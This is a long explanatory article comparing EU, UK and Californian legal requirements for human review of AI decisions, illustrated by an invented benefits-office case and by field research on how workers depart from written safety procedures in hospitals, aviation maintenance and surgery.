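# Legally required human oversight of AI: what the rules say and what reviewers do

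## What does the law require a human overseer of AI to do?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system or reviews its outputs, with the power to correct, reject or stop them. Legislators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and some American states now require it, or attach legal consequences to its absence, where software helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. They assume that machines make errors and that a competent reviewer will catch some of them. How many the reviewer catches depends a good deal on working conditions. Researchers in resilience engineering, an older field, study such conditions to learn how work in risky settings stays safe, and they have long found that written procedures differ from actual practice.

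### One officer and sixty recommendations

In an invented case, a city's benefits office buys software that reads applications for housing support and recommends approval or rejection. Dana, a benefits officer, must confirm or refuse each recommendation before it takes effect. Her screen shows the applicant's name, a score of 82 out of 100 for "risk of ineligibility", the word "reject" and two buttons. The full file, with payslips, tenancy agreement and letters, is in another system and takes about twenty minutes to read. Dana has sixty cases a day, which leaves seven minutes for each in a seven-hour day.

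Dana is the reviewer, the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. If she approves the application against the software's advice, that is an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. If the software misread a payslip and the applicant does qualify, Dana may still click "reject" because a score of 82 looks decisive. In another case, the software may recommend approval without raising a flag, and Dana may therefore miss an undeclared income that the file would have shown her. Psychologists count both mistakes as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output. If Dana would have clicked the same button whatever the file contained, her review was nominal, meaning that the office recorded it but it had no realistic chance of changing the outcome.

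A law that requires "human oversight" may mean either of two jobs, or both. Dana approves decisions one at a time, so she needs the file and the time to read it. Her manager watches the weekly figures for odd movements and can switch the software off. He needs statistics, some idea of what normal looks like, and permission to halt a service that the city has paid for. They also catch different errors. Dana sees one applicant at a time, so she will probably not notice if an update doubles the rejections of self-employed applicants, and the manager will never learn about the misread payslip.

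The city council members who voted for the software pictured an experienced officer weighing its advice against the documents. Researchers call this work-as-imagined, the job as pictured by people who do not do it, such as legislators and managers. Work-as-prescribed is the job as laws, procedures and manuals set it out. Under the office manual, Dana must consider all relevant documents before confirming. Work-as-done is the job as people do it with the time, tools and pressures of the day. Dana opens the file only when the score falls between 40 and 60, and otherwise goes by the score. Work-as-disclosed is what workers say or record about how they do the job. Dana ticks a box marked "documents considered" at the end of each case, and if an auditor asked her, she might well describe the procedure in the manual. Her habit of opening only the middling files is a workaround, a departure from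 the prescribed procedure that gets the job done when the procedure obstructs it. It would be unfair to call this laziness, since reading all sixty files would take her twenty hours.

This vocabulary comes from French-language ergonomics. In *L'analyse du travail* (1955), the psychologists André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge distinguished the task (what a job demands of the worker) from the activity (what the worker does in response), and treated the activity as something to observe in its own right. Later French ergonomists spoke of prescribed work and real work. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher and one of the founders of resilience engineering, gave the contrast its current English names, work-as-imagined and work-as-done, and the ergonomist Steven Shorrock later popularized the fourfold version. Hollnagel does not treat a gap between the two as proof of misconduct, because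 no procedure fits every condition workers meet, and their adjustments are usually why things go well.

An oversight law prescribes how a reviewer should work ("work-as-prescribed"), and its drafters had some idea of how that work would be done ("work-as-imagined"). One way to infer what they imagined is to check whether the legal wording covers the reviewer's time, her knowledge of the system, the information in front of her, and her authority to disagree.

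### The EU AI Act: a system that people can oversee

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops or supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the invented case, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. The Act's human oversight duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing, migration and eligibility for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts.

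Article 14 covers human oversight. In the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider may build the measures into the system, identify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to deliver the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversight "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to exercise five listed abilities.

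The first ability, in point (a), is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". For Dana this might mean knowing that the software reads scanned payslips badly. Her manager is better placed to do much of what point (a) describes, because unexpected performance tends to show only across many cases.

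Point (b) requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely, or over-rely, on the output automatically, which the drafters call "automation bias". They were particularly concerned with recommendation systems like Dana's. They seem to have assumed that being aware of a bias protects people from it, but that is a question for experiments.

Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for interpreting it. This is hard because the same score can mean different things. Dana's 82 might be a probability, a rank among this month's applicants, or an index with no natural unit. If it is a well-calibrated probability of ineligibility, about eighteen in every hundred applicants with that score are eligible, and rejecting everyone with that score would wrong them. If it is a rank, Dana can't infer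 from it how many such applicants are eligible.

Point (d) is the ability to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) is the ability to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The safe state is harder to picture for a benefits office than for a robot arm. It presumably means that applications go back to human officers, which is safe only if the office still employs enough of them.

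The paragraph uses the word "enabled", so a provider complies with Article 14 by supplying a system that a suitably placed person could oversee. The article does not oblige Dana to open a file, or the city to give her more than seven minutes. The information it covers is mostly about the system: its limits, its output and the means of reading that output. It does not mention the applicant's own documents, which Dana would need to find the misread payslip.

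Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. No other part of Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where one might most want it, if requiring two reviewers is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

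### What the deployer owes the reviewer

Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It leaves all four terms undefined. Competence and training correspond to knowledge, and authority corresponds to the power of override in Article 14. "Support" is the vaguest term. It could mean a help desk, a sympathetic manager, access to the case file, or enough time, and a regulator looking for a duty about caseload in the Act would probably start with that word.

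The regulator would then have to deal with paragraph 3, which preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has identified. Staffing is a matter of resources, so a city that gives Dana sixty cases a day can argue that the Act left this choice to the city, because the duty to assign supported reviewers is "without prejudice" to that freedom. An applicant's lawyer can answer that the freedom exists for the purpose of carrying out the oversight, and that a reviewer without time lacks the necessary support to do so. The text does not settle which of them is right. The lawyer might do better with the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law, which paragraph 3 also protects.

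Other parts of Article 26 support oversight through monitoring. Deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor how it operates, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities when they have reason to think that it presents a risk. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. The paragraph on searching recorded footage for a suspect comes close to banning nominal review, because it forbids police from taking any decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely" on the search system's output.

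None of this binds anyone yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including the one in Dana's office, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as sixteen and twelve months. The regulation did not change the deployer's central duties, since in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the July 2026 consolidation, the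 first three paragraphs of Article 26 read as they did before.

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. EU product law usually states a general requirement in the statute and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A provider who follows a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to comply. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC put human oversight, logging and transparency in a draft numbered prEN 18229-1, but when the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, no finished standard existed for any part of Article 14. The Commission had also not yet issued the guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including oversight, that Article 96 obliges it to write. Until a provider has a standard or guidelines to work from, its own engineers and lawyers decide what "effectively" means in Article 14. Standards for AI systems may do little for Dana,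 because her caseload depends on the city's budget, and a software standard has no obvious way to change that.

### GDPR Article 22: when a reviewer changes the legal category

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability, health or performance at work. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, and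 a law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

A human reviewer can therefore be involved in two ways. Dana's involvement before the decision may take it out of Article 22, because it is then no longer "solely" automated. If nobody was involved before the decision, a reviewer may come in afterwards, at the applicant's request, as a remedy. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's boroughs by their innovation office and a law firm, draws the same distinction for British law, where human review first helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated and is then also a task that data protection law imposes.

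The first of these creates an awkward incentive, because an organisation can avoid the restriction by showing that a human is in the process. If any human involvement is enough, a hurried review costs less than a careful one. The restriction's reach therefore depends on how much the human has to do, which Article 22 addresses only through the word "solely". The usual standard, that involvement must be "meaningful", comes from guidance. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one made about a person, by technical means, without meaningful human involvement. In guidelines issued in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for more than a token gesture, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. This covers authority, knowledge and information, but not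 time. On information it goes beyond Article 14 of the AI Act, because "all the relevant data" would include the payslips. The guidelines do not bind courts, though courts have begun to rule on reviews that were mostly a formality.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, Privacy Track reported in *Automated Recruitment* in December 2026. Privacy Track expects the action to test whether human review is genuine, regardless of how an employer labels its tool.

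In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a data law bill separate from the Omnibus on AI. The right not to be subject to automated decisions would become a list of conditions under which organisations may make them, and a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. This would reduce protection, but it would also give employers and lenders less reason to stage an unnecessary human review just to keep a decision from being classed as automated. Rijo's October 2026 explainer still treats the existing Article 22 as the rule in force.

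### The United Kingdom: "meaningful" becomes a statutory word

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in the UK's version of the GDPR. They took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects if they provide the required safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

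Unlike the EU text, Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Parliament has thus written into statute what used to be guidance, and a nominal review should no longer take a decision out of the rules. The article names one factor for judging whether involvement is meaningful. The commentary *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* quotes the requirement to consider, "among other things", the extent to which profiling produced the decision. Dana's score is profiling, so the more her answer depends on it, the weaker the city's claim that she was meaningfully involved. This factor is sensible, but it concerns the machine's share in the decision, and a judge would have to work out Dana's share from what remains. Her time, training, access to the file and power to refuse all fall under "other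 things".

The safeguards are in Article 22C, in the part of the Act headed *Data protection and privacy*. Organisations must tell people about the decisions taken about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Representations can help the reviewer as well as the applicant, because a letter explaining the payslip gives her new information. The Article does not say that the intervention must be "meaningful". The parallel rules for law enforcement, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), come closer, because they apply the test to the reconsideration of a decision as well as to the original decision. A police force that reconsiders a decision must therefore consider how far profiling produced the second conclusion too. Without this requirement, the force could respond to a complaint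 about one score by relying on another.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule that seven minutes with a score and no file does not count, or that a convenient but cursory procedure does. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a consultation on 31 March 2026 on guidance to match the new articles.

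Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considers all this inadequate. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the report makes 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights and a duty to disclose when AI is in use and explain its purpose.

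*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wanted the reviewer to have enough information and independence to reach an objective view, one not simply shaped by the system's output. This is a demanding standard of independence, and neither Article 14 nor Article 22A includes it. Read strictly, the committee's standard would require Dana to form a view of the file before seeing the score, but her office's screen shows her the score first.

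Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government who was writing in a personal capacity, adds a condition from engineering. The reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on her judgement "within the time available". This condition makes time a limit the reviewer must work within, but doesn't specify who sets it.

The committee also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the bodies that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. The same complaint could apply to deployers and their employees, since a city that takes on risk from a software company can pass it on to Dana, whose name is on the decision.

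The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### California: a definition of involvement, and a duty to corroborate

American law on human oversight of AI is mostly state law. Colorado has legislated on automated decisions, and California has two texts that describe the reviewer's task in more detail than the European ones do.

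The older of the two is a set of privacy regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people in employment, lending, housing, education or health care have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. The agency's definition of human involvement has three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. She must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

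All three parts must hold, and the second is valuable because it governs what the reviewer does. Article 14 requires that someone be able to interpret and override the output, while the Californian test requires that someone actually review and analyse it, along with other relevant information. Dana would fail the second part on every case where she left the file closed, although the regulations wouldn't apply to her anyway because they cover businesses, not cities. The structure otherwise follows GDPR Article 22. A business whose reviewers pass the test is exempt from the rules on notice, access and opting out, so it again has a reason to describe its reviewers generously. The agency set no minimum for the analysis, so on some readings a reviewer who glances at a second document has analysed other relevant information.

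The newer law, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), covers people at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), which includes the final text, it became Chapter 859 of that year's statutes and adds a new part to the Labor Code. Its duties begin on 1 July 2027. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains its two thresholds. An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Tobey, Carr and Atleson found no such ban in any other American state. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a human "corroborate" the output. After the decision, the employer must notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used.

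SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a critical commentary that draws on several law firms' analyses, describes how the reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel records, work product, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If she cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The legislature has gone further than the other drafters by indicating where the reviewer should look and by making her negative finding binding, so a supervisor who dismissed the worker on the score anyway would be breaking the law. An officer in Dana's position, who has only as much authority as her manager tolerates, has no comparable guidance or legal backing.

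Corroborating an output means looking only for material that supports it, and a personnel file of any thickness will usually contain some. An earlier version of the bill required more. The California Legislature's *SB 947*, a committee analysis from June 2026, describes a human reviewer who must "conduct an independent investigation" and compile the supporting information. Summaries of the Act as signed mention only corroborating the output. Neither Tobey and colleagues nor SmarterArticles reports any rule on the reviewer's training or how much time the reviewer should have. The threshold is also weak, since an employer that describes the score as one factor among several may claim that it did not rely solely or primarily on the system. Workers cannot sue, so public officials will have to test such claims. SmarterArticles puts the penalty at up to 500 dollars per violation.

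Knowing that supervisors can override a system may not show whether they do, as in a case the same commentary describes. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the federal labour board that the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that any automatic system dismissed people, and said that supervisors could override the process. At the Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500 full-time staff, the company had dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency in about thirteen months. Both statements about the system could be true, since supervisors could have had the power to override it without using that power. The published figures do not include overrides, so they don't show how often supervisors used it. SB 947 would require more than Amazon described, because someone would have to gather evidence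 before each dismissal that rested mainly on the system.

### Time, knowledge, information and authority compared

The table compares the texts. "Unstated" means the provision itself has no requirement on the point, though a court might still infer one.

| Text | Time | Knowledge | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Unstated | The system's capacities and limits, automation bias, how to read the output | The output and tools for interpreting it; the case file is unstated | To disregard, override, reverse or stop |
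| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Unstated, unless "necessary support" includes it | "Competence" and "training" | Suitable input data, where the deployer controls it | "Authority", undefined |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Unstated | Unstated; competence in the guidelines | Unstated; all relevant data in the guidelines | Unstated; power to change the decision in the guidelines |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Unstated | Unstated | The applicant's representations, once a solely automated decision is challenged | Unstated |
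| California privacy regulations | Unstated | How to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision |
| California SB 947 | None in the summaries | None in the summaries | Supporting evidence from outside the system | An output that the reviewer rejects is unusable |

The first column shows that none of these drafters set a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload, or even a general duty to allow enough time or keep caseloads manageable. The omission is defensible because cases differ, and a rule of twenty minutes per file would waste time on the easy ones and might teach officers to wait out the twenty minutes. Drafters may also have thought that "effectively", "support" and "meaningful" imply adequate time, and a court may yet agree with them. Commentary that mentions time can even favour shorter reviews. LOTI and Shoosmiths want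 human review to be "timely, meaningful, and competent", and "timely" most naturally refers to how soon the applicant gets an answer. An office that has to answer sooner with the same staff will give each file less time.

The deployer therefore controls how much time Dana has for each case, and the other requirements depend on that time. Her training in the software's weaknesses is of little use on a case where she has no time to look for them, and although she has access to the payslips, she has at most seven minutes to read them. She still has the authority to override the software, but to use it responsibly she needs a reason, which she has to find in the file.

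If the rejected applicant with the misread payslip sued the city in an EU country after December 2027, the city could produce the provider's manual, Dana's training certificate, a job description containing the word "authority" and six months of logs. It would have a fair defence under Articles 14 and 26 unless the court interpreted the requirement to give overseers "support" as limiting their caseload. The applicant's claim under GDPR Article 22 would be stronger because, under the guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and Dana did not open the file. In Britain, the court would have to decide whether her involvement was meaningful, with only one statutory factor to guide it. That factor, the weight of profiling, counts against the city. In any of these courts, the applicant would first have to prove what Dana did in those seven minutes, despite a ticked box in the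 city's record saying "documents considered".

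## What have field studies of safety-critical work found about procedures and practice?

According to the city's records, Dana considered the documents in all sixty cases, but the records don't show how many files she opened. Signatures and ticked boxes in hospitals and airlines are limited in the same way, so researchers have observed work on wards and in aircraft hangars and compared it with the paperwork. They have mostly found that staff often depart from written procedures, for reasons the staff can explain, and that the records show only some of these departures.

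### How researchers study the gap

In the basic method, a researcher follows a worker through ordinary shifts, writes down each step, and later compares the notes with the written procedure. Anthropologists call a long study of this kind an ethnography. Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, used one to learn how road maintenance crews judged the risks of breaking health and safety rules. The length matters because people tend to behave well when they are first observed, and because researchers can't schedule the conditions that make a procedure unworkable, such as a dead scanner or an evening shift two people short.

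Researchers can learn things from interviews that they cannot observe, provided they ask about a real case. If a researcher asks Dana how she reviews applications, she will probably recite the manual. It works better to ask about the last application that gave her trouble and have her reconstruct the review step by step. The interviewer then asks, for each decision, what was on the screen, what she expected, and what would have made her open the file. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a version of this, the critical decision method, in the 1980s, partly from interviews with fire commanders. Its weakness is that people tend to remember events as more orderly than they were.

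The third method is to compare the records with what observers saw. Records are easy to collect and cover far more cases than anyone could watch, but a log holds only the events its designers chose to capture, and a worker can often produce the right entry without doing the work behind it. Surveys can miss how the work was done. Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023) point out in *The importance of understanding work-as-done* that an employee may describe a day as a list of finished tasks, while an observer also sees how she finished them and dealt with competing demands. She may also prefer not to mention some things. In *Mind the Gap*, a set of slides from 2021, Shorrock calls work that people do but do not disclose "taboo", and gives the preparation of intravenous injections as an example.

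### Nurses and the barcode

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on a drug's package and the patient's wristband before giving the drug. Software compares them with the prescription and raises an alert if they do not match. A nurse can override the alert, or give the drug without scanning, but has to enter a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses and interviewed 29, along with pharmacists and managers. They also sat in on staff meetings and took part in an exercise in which a hospital team listed 202 ways that giving medication could go wrong. They analysed one month of override records from four of the hospitals, covering 307,698 drug administrations.

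A study of how nurses scan barcodes when giving medicine found fifteen types of workaround. Nurses had attached copies of patients' wristband barcodes to doorjambs, carts and their own belts so that they could scan a patient without going to the bed. Some scanned one packet several times when the dose came in several packets. Others loaded a cart with drugs for several patients, all scanned in advance. The 31 probable causes included chewed wristbands, dying batteries, carts too big for the patients' rooms, and medicine barcodes that would not scan because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

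According to the logs, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications. That figure leaves out some departures from procedure. When a nurse scans the copy of a patient's barcode on the doorjamb, for example, the software registers the right patient and the right drug. Koppel and colleagues list the evidence behind each of fifteen types of workaround. The logs contributed to only three, while observation contributed to thirteen. Only observation revealed the type in which the nurse took the scanner into the room and left the cart in the corridor with its warning display out of sight. Observation missed two others, which emerged from interviews, meetings and the failure exercise. The logs also gave little information about motives. For more than three-quarters of the medication overrides that the researchers could classify, the stated reason amounted to the barcode not scanning, with no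 indication of why.

One of the fifteen concerns a second reviewer. Hospitals often require another nurse to confirm a high-risk drug before the first nurse gives it, but the second nurse sometimes confirmed without looking at the drug. The review was then nominal, even though the record had two names on it. The EU AI Act similarly requires two people to verify a biometric identification separately.

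The nurses knew someone was watching, which if anything would have made them more careful. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how often each workaround happened or whether it harmed anyone. Over one year, 23,828 alerts at four of the hospitals apparently led nurses to change what they were about to do, and the study did not conclude that scanning was useless.

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports how often nurses in four Dutch hospitals used workarounds. Trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses through 5,793 drug administrations. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the students were recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the hospital's own procedures. They found at least one workaround in 62.7% of administrations.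 The most common kind was a departure from the procedure itself, such as not scanning at all. The difference between this figure and the American 10.3% can't be used as the share of workarounds that logs miss, because the two studies covered different hospitals and counted different things.

In the Dutch data, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer, after adjustment for other factors. The nurse's experience made no significant difference. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), an earlier analysis of the same observations, found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when there was a workaround. This makes it hard to treat the workarounds as harmless,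 but it does not prove that they caused the errors, because a chaotic evening could produce both.

### Mechanics and the manual

Aircraft mechanics work from manuals and sign for each task. McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000) visited four maintenance companies and gave technicians a questionnaire as they finished a job (*Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*). In 34% of the 286 responses, the technician reported not following the official procedure. The most common reasons were that there was an easier way (45%) or a quicker one (43%). These are self-reports, but the true share was probably no lower, because few people admit to breaches they did not commit.

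The four companies managed safety differently. One had an explicit policy on human factors, and another relied heavily on suspending licences after an incident. Yet the reported rate of departure from procedures ranged from 30% to 47%, with no significant difference between companies. McDonald and colleagues infer that mechanics share a professional culture that is largely independent of their employer. With 286 questionnaires, they could have missed a real difference, but the finding should still worry anyone who judges a city's oversight of its software by its written policy.

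Managers and mechanics also disagreed about the mechanic's job. Managers thought it was to follow the procedures, while mechanics thought it was to use their knowledge to keep the aircraft safe, with the procedures as an aid. Many managers admitted that production would slow badly if everyone followed the manual exactly. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, traces the disagreement to the signature. A supervisor takes a sign-off to mean that the mechanic followed the applicable procedures, whereas the mechanic means that the job got done despite missing parts or a half-hour turnaround. Dana's tick beside "documents considered" could be equally ambiguous, since she may mean only that she dealt with the case responsibly.

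*An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008), a report for Australia's transport safety investigators, collects further surveys. More than 30% of licensed Australian aircraft engineers said they had signed off a task before finishing it, and more than 90% said they had done a job without the correct tools or equipment. In another survey, about half of the airline mechanics had consulted a "black book", a private notebook of technical data, in the previous six months. The official manuals were seldom inaccurate, but only 13% of American technicians agreed that "the manual writer understands how I do maintenance".

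An auditor who read only the paperwork would have missed most of this. McDonald and colleagues distinguish audits that check whether documents are complete, audits that inspect the facilities, and audits that sample how people do the work. Only one of the four companies described a systematic approach to all three. A regulator who asked Dana's city for its logs and training certificates would be auditing documents.

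### The surgical checklist in Ontario

In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating teams, who were to confirm aloud, at set moments, details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In the first trial, deaths within thirty days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. After these results, Ontario pressed all its hospitals to adopt a checklist.

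Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked each hospital when it had started using a checklist and compared results for the three months before and after. The 101 hospitals studied performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The death rate, 0.71% before the checklist, did not fall significantly either, and readmissions and emergency visits did not improve.

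Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, questioned in an accompanying editorial whether the teams had really used the checklist. The hospitals had reported their own compliance, and his criticism gave The Hospitalist its headline, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Leape's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the teams in the 2009 trial also skipped items and their patients still did better. Some commentators credit a change in culture that came with the trial, which an instruction from a health ministry may not produce. Ontario also started with much lower rates of death and complication, so it had less room to improve, and three months may be too short for a team to change its habits. Urbach and colleagues could not choose between these explanations because they had data on patient outcomes but not on what happened in the operating room. If wrong decisions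 did not fall after a government mandated human review of AI, it could not tell why from compliance returns alone.

### How a departure becomes the norm

In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational scholar, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and called the process behind it practical drift. Planners write a rule for the worst day, when several units depend closely on one another. Most days are easier, so the rule looks wasteful and each unit trims it to suit its own work. The trimmed version works, and newcomers learn it as the normal way. The danger comes when the units again depend on one another and each assumes that the others still follow the original rule. In Iraq the helicopter crews had got used to using a different radio frequency from the fighter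 pilots, so neither could hear the other.

Dekker draws together several conditions that encourage drift. Managers can easily measure punctuality and output, but not how much safety their staff have given up to achieve them. Each time staff move a little further from a rule and succeed, that departure also becomes the baseline for the next one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The people involved do not feel that they are breaking rules, because they are doing what competent colleagues do.

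Dana's habit could have developed without her ever deciding to stop reviewing most of the files. Suppose that in her first month she opened every file with a score between 20 and 80. In a busy week she narrowed the range to between 30 and 70, nobody complained, and she never widened it again. During a holiday backlog she narrowed it further, to between 40 and 60.

Drift is easier to recognise after a disaster than before one. Researchers who work backwards from a crash will nearly always find departures from procedure, but Dekker warns that this proves little, because uneventful operations may contain just as many. His warning also applies to drift, since some practices drift for decades without an accident and some drift towards something better than the original rule.

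### Two views of a broken rule

Dekker's 2003 paper describes two models of procedures that managers hold, often without noticing. In the first, a procedure is the safest way to do a job because somebody has thought it through in advance, and following it only requires matching the situation to the instruction. On this view, safety comes from compliance, and an organisation improves by teaching and enforcing its procedures.

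In the second model, a procedure is one of several resources a skilled person uses to do a job. No procedure can cover every circumstance or specify when it applies, so safety depends on people who can judge when and how to adapt it. An organisation improves by finding out why practice differs from the rule and by training that judgement. As evidence, Dekker cites work-to-rule strikes, in which staff halt a service by following its rules exactly, and the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949, where firefighters died because they kept carrying their heavy tools, as ordered.

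Neither model removes what Dekker calls a double bind. Investigators will blame people for inflexibility if they cause an accident by following a procedure that does not fit the situation, and for deviating if they adapt the procedure and fail. Dekker's main example is the Swissair flight that crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 with 229 people aboard. After the crew smelled smoke, the co-pilot suggested descending rapidly and dumping fuel early, while the captain insisted on working through the checklists. Canadian investigators later calculated that even an immediate diversion would not have got the aircraft down in time, which weakens the example, but the case still shows how little the crew could know about whether to adapt. Dekker argues that more pressure to comply worsens the bind, because people then wait for stronger evidence before departing from the rule and may run out of time.

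In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and drew a similar distinction between two views. In the first, experts write rules as fixed, comprehensive limits on workers' choices, and violations are bad behaviour for managers to suppress. In the second, skilled workers construct and revise the rules where they work, and competence largely means adapting them to varied conditions. A manager who held the first view would retrain or discipline the 34% of mechanics who left the manual aside, while one who held the second would treat that figure as information about the manual and might send someone to the hangar to find out which pages cause trouble. Hale and Borys draw on both views to propose a way of managing rules that centres on monitoring and changing them.

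### When the rule was right

Some departures from procedure are dangerous even when the reasons for them are good. A nurse who mutes the scanner so that patients can sleep will not hear the next warning that she has the wrong drug. Much of the sociological research that Dekker admires tries to explain why a departure made sense to the people involved, and a reader can easily move from understanding a practice to approving of it. The workers' pride in their skill makes this easier. McDonald and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the mechanics, warn that once an unofficial method is routine it becomes "impervious to scrutiny", and nobody then has an objective standard of safety.

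Some of the evidence does not start from accidents. Hobbs reports that engineers who frequently violate procedures are more likely to be involved in a maintenance incident than those who follow them more closely. The Dutch observers watched ordinary rounds, most of them uneventful, and found more errors where there were workarounds. Dekker's point that departures are everywhere is a good objection to many accident reports, but a weaker one to these comparisons.

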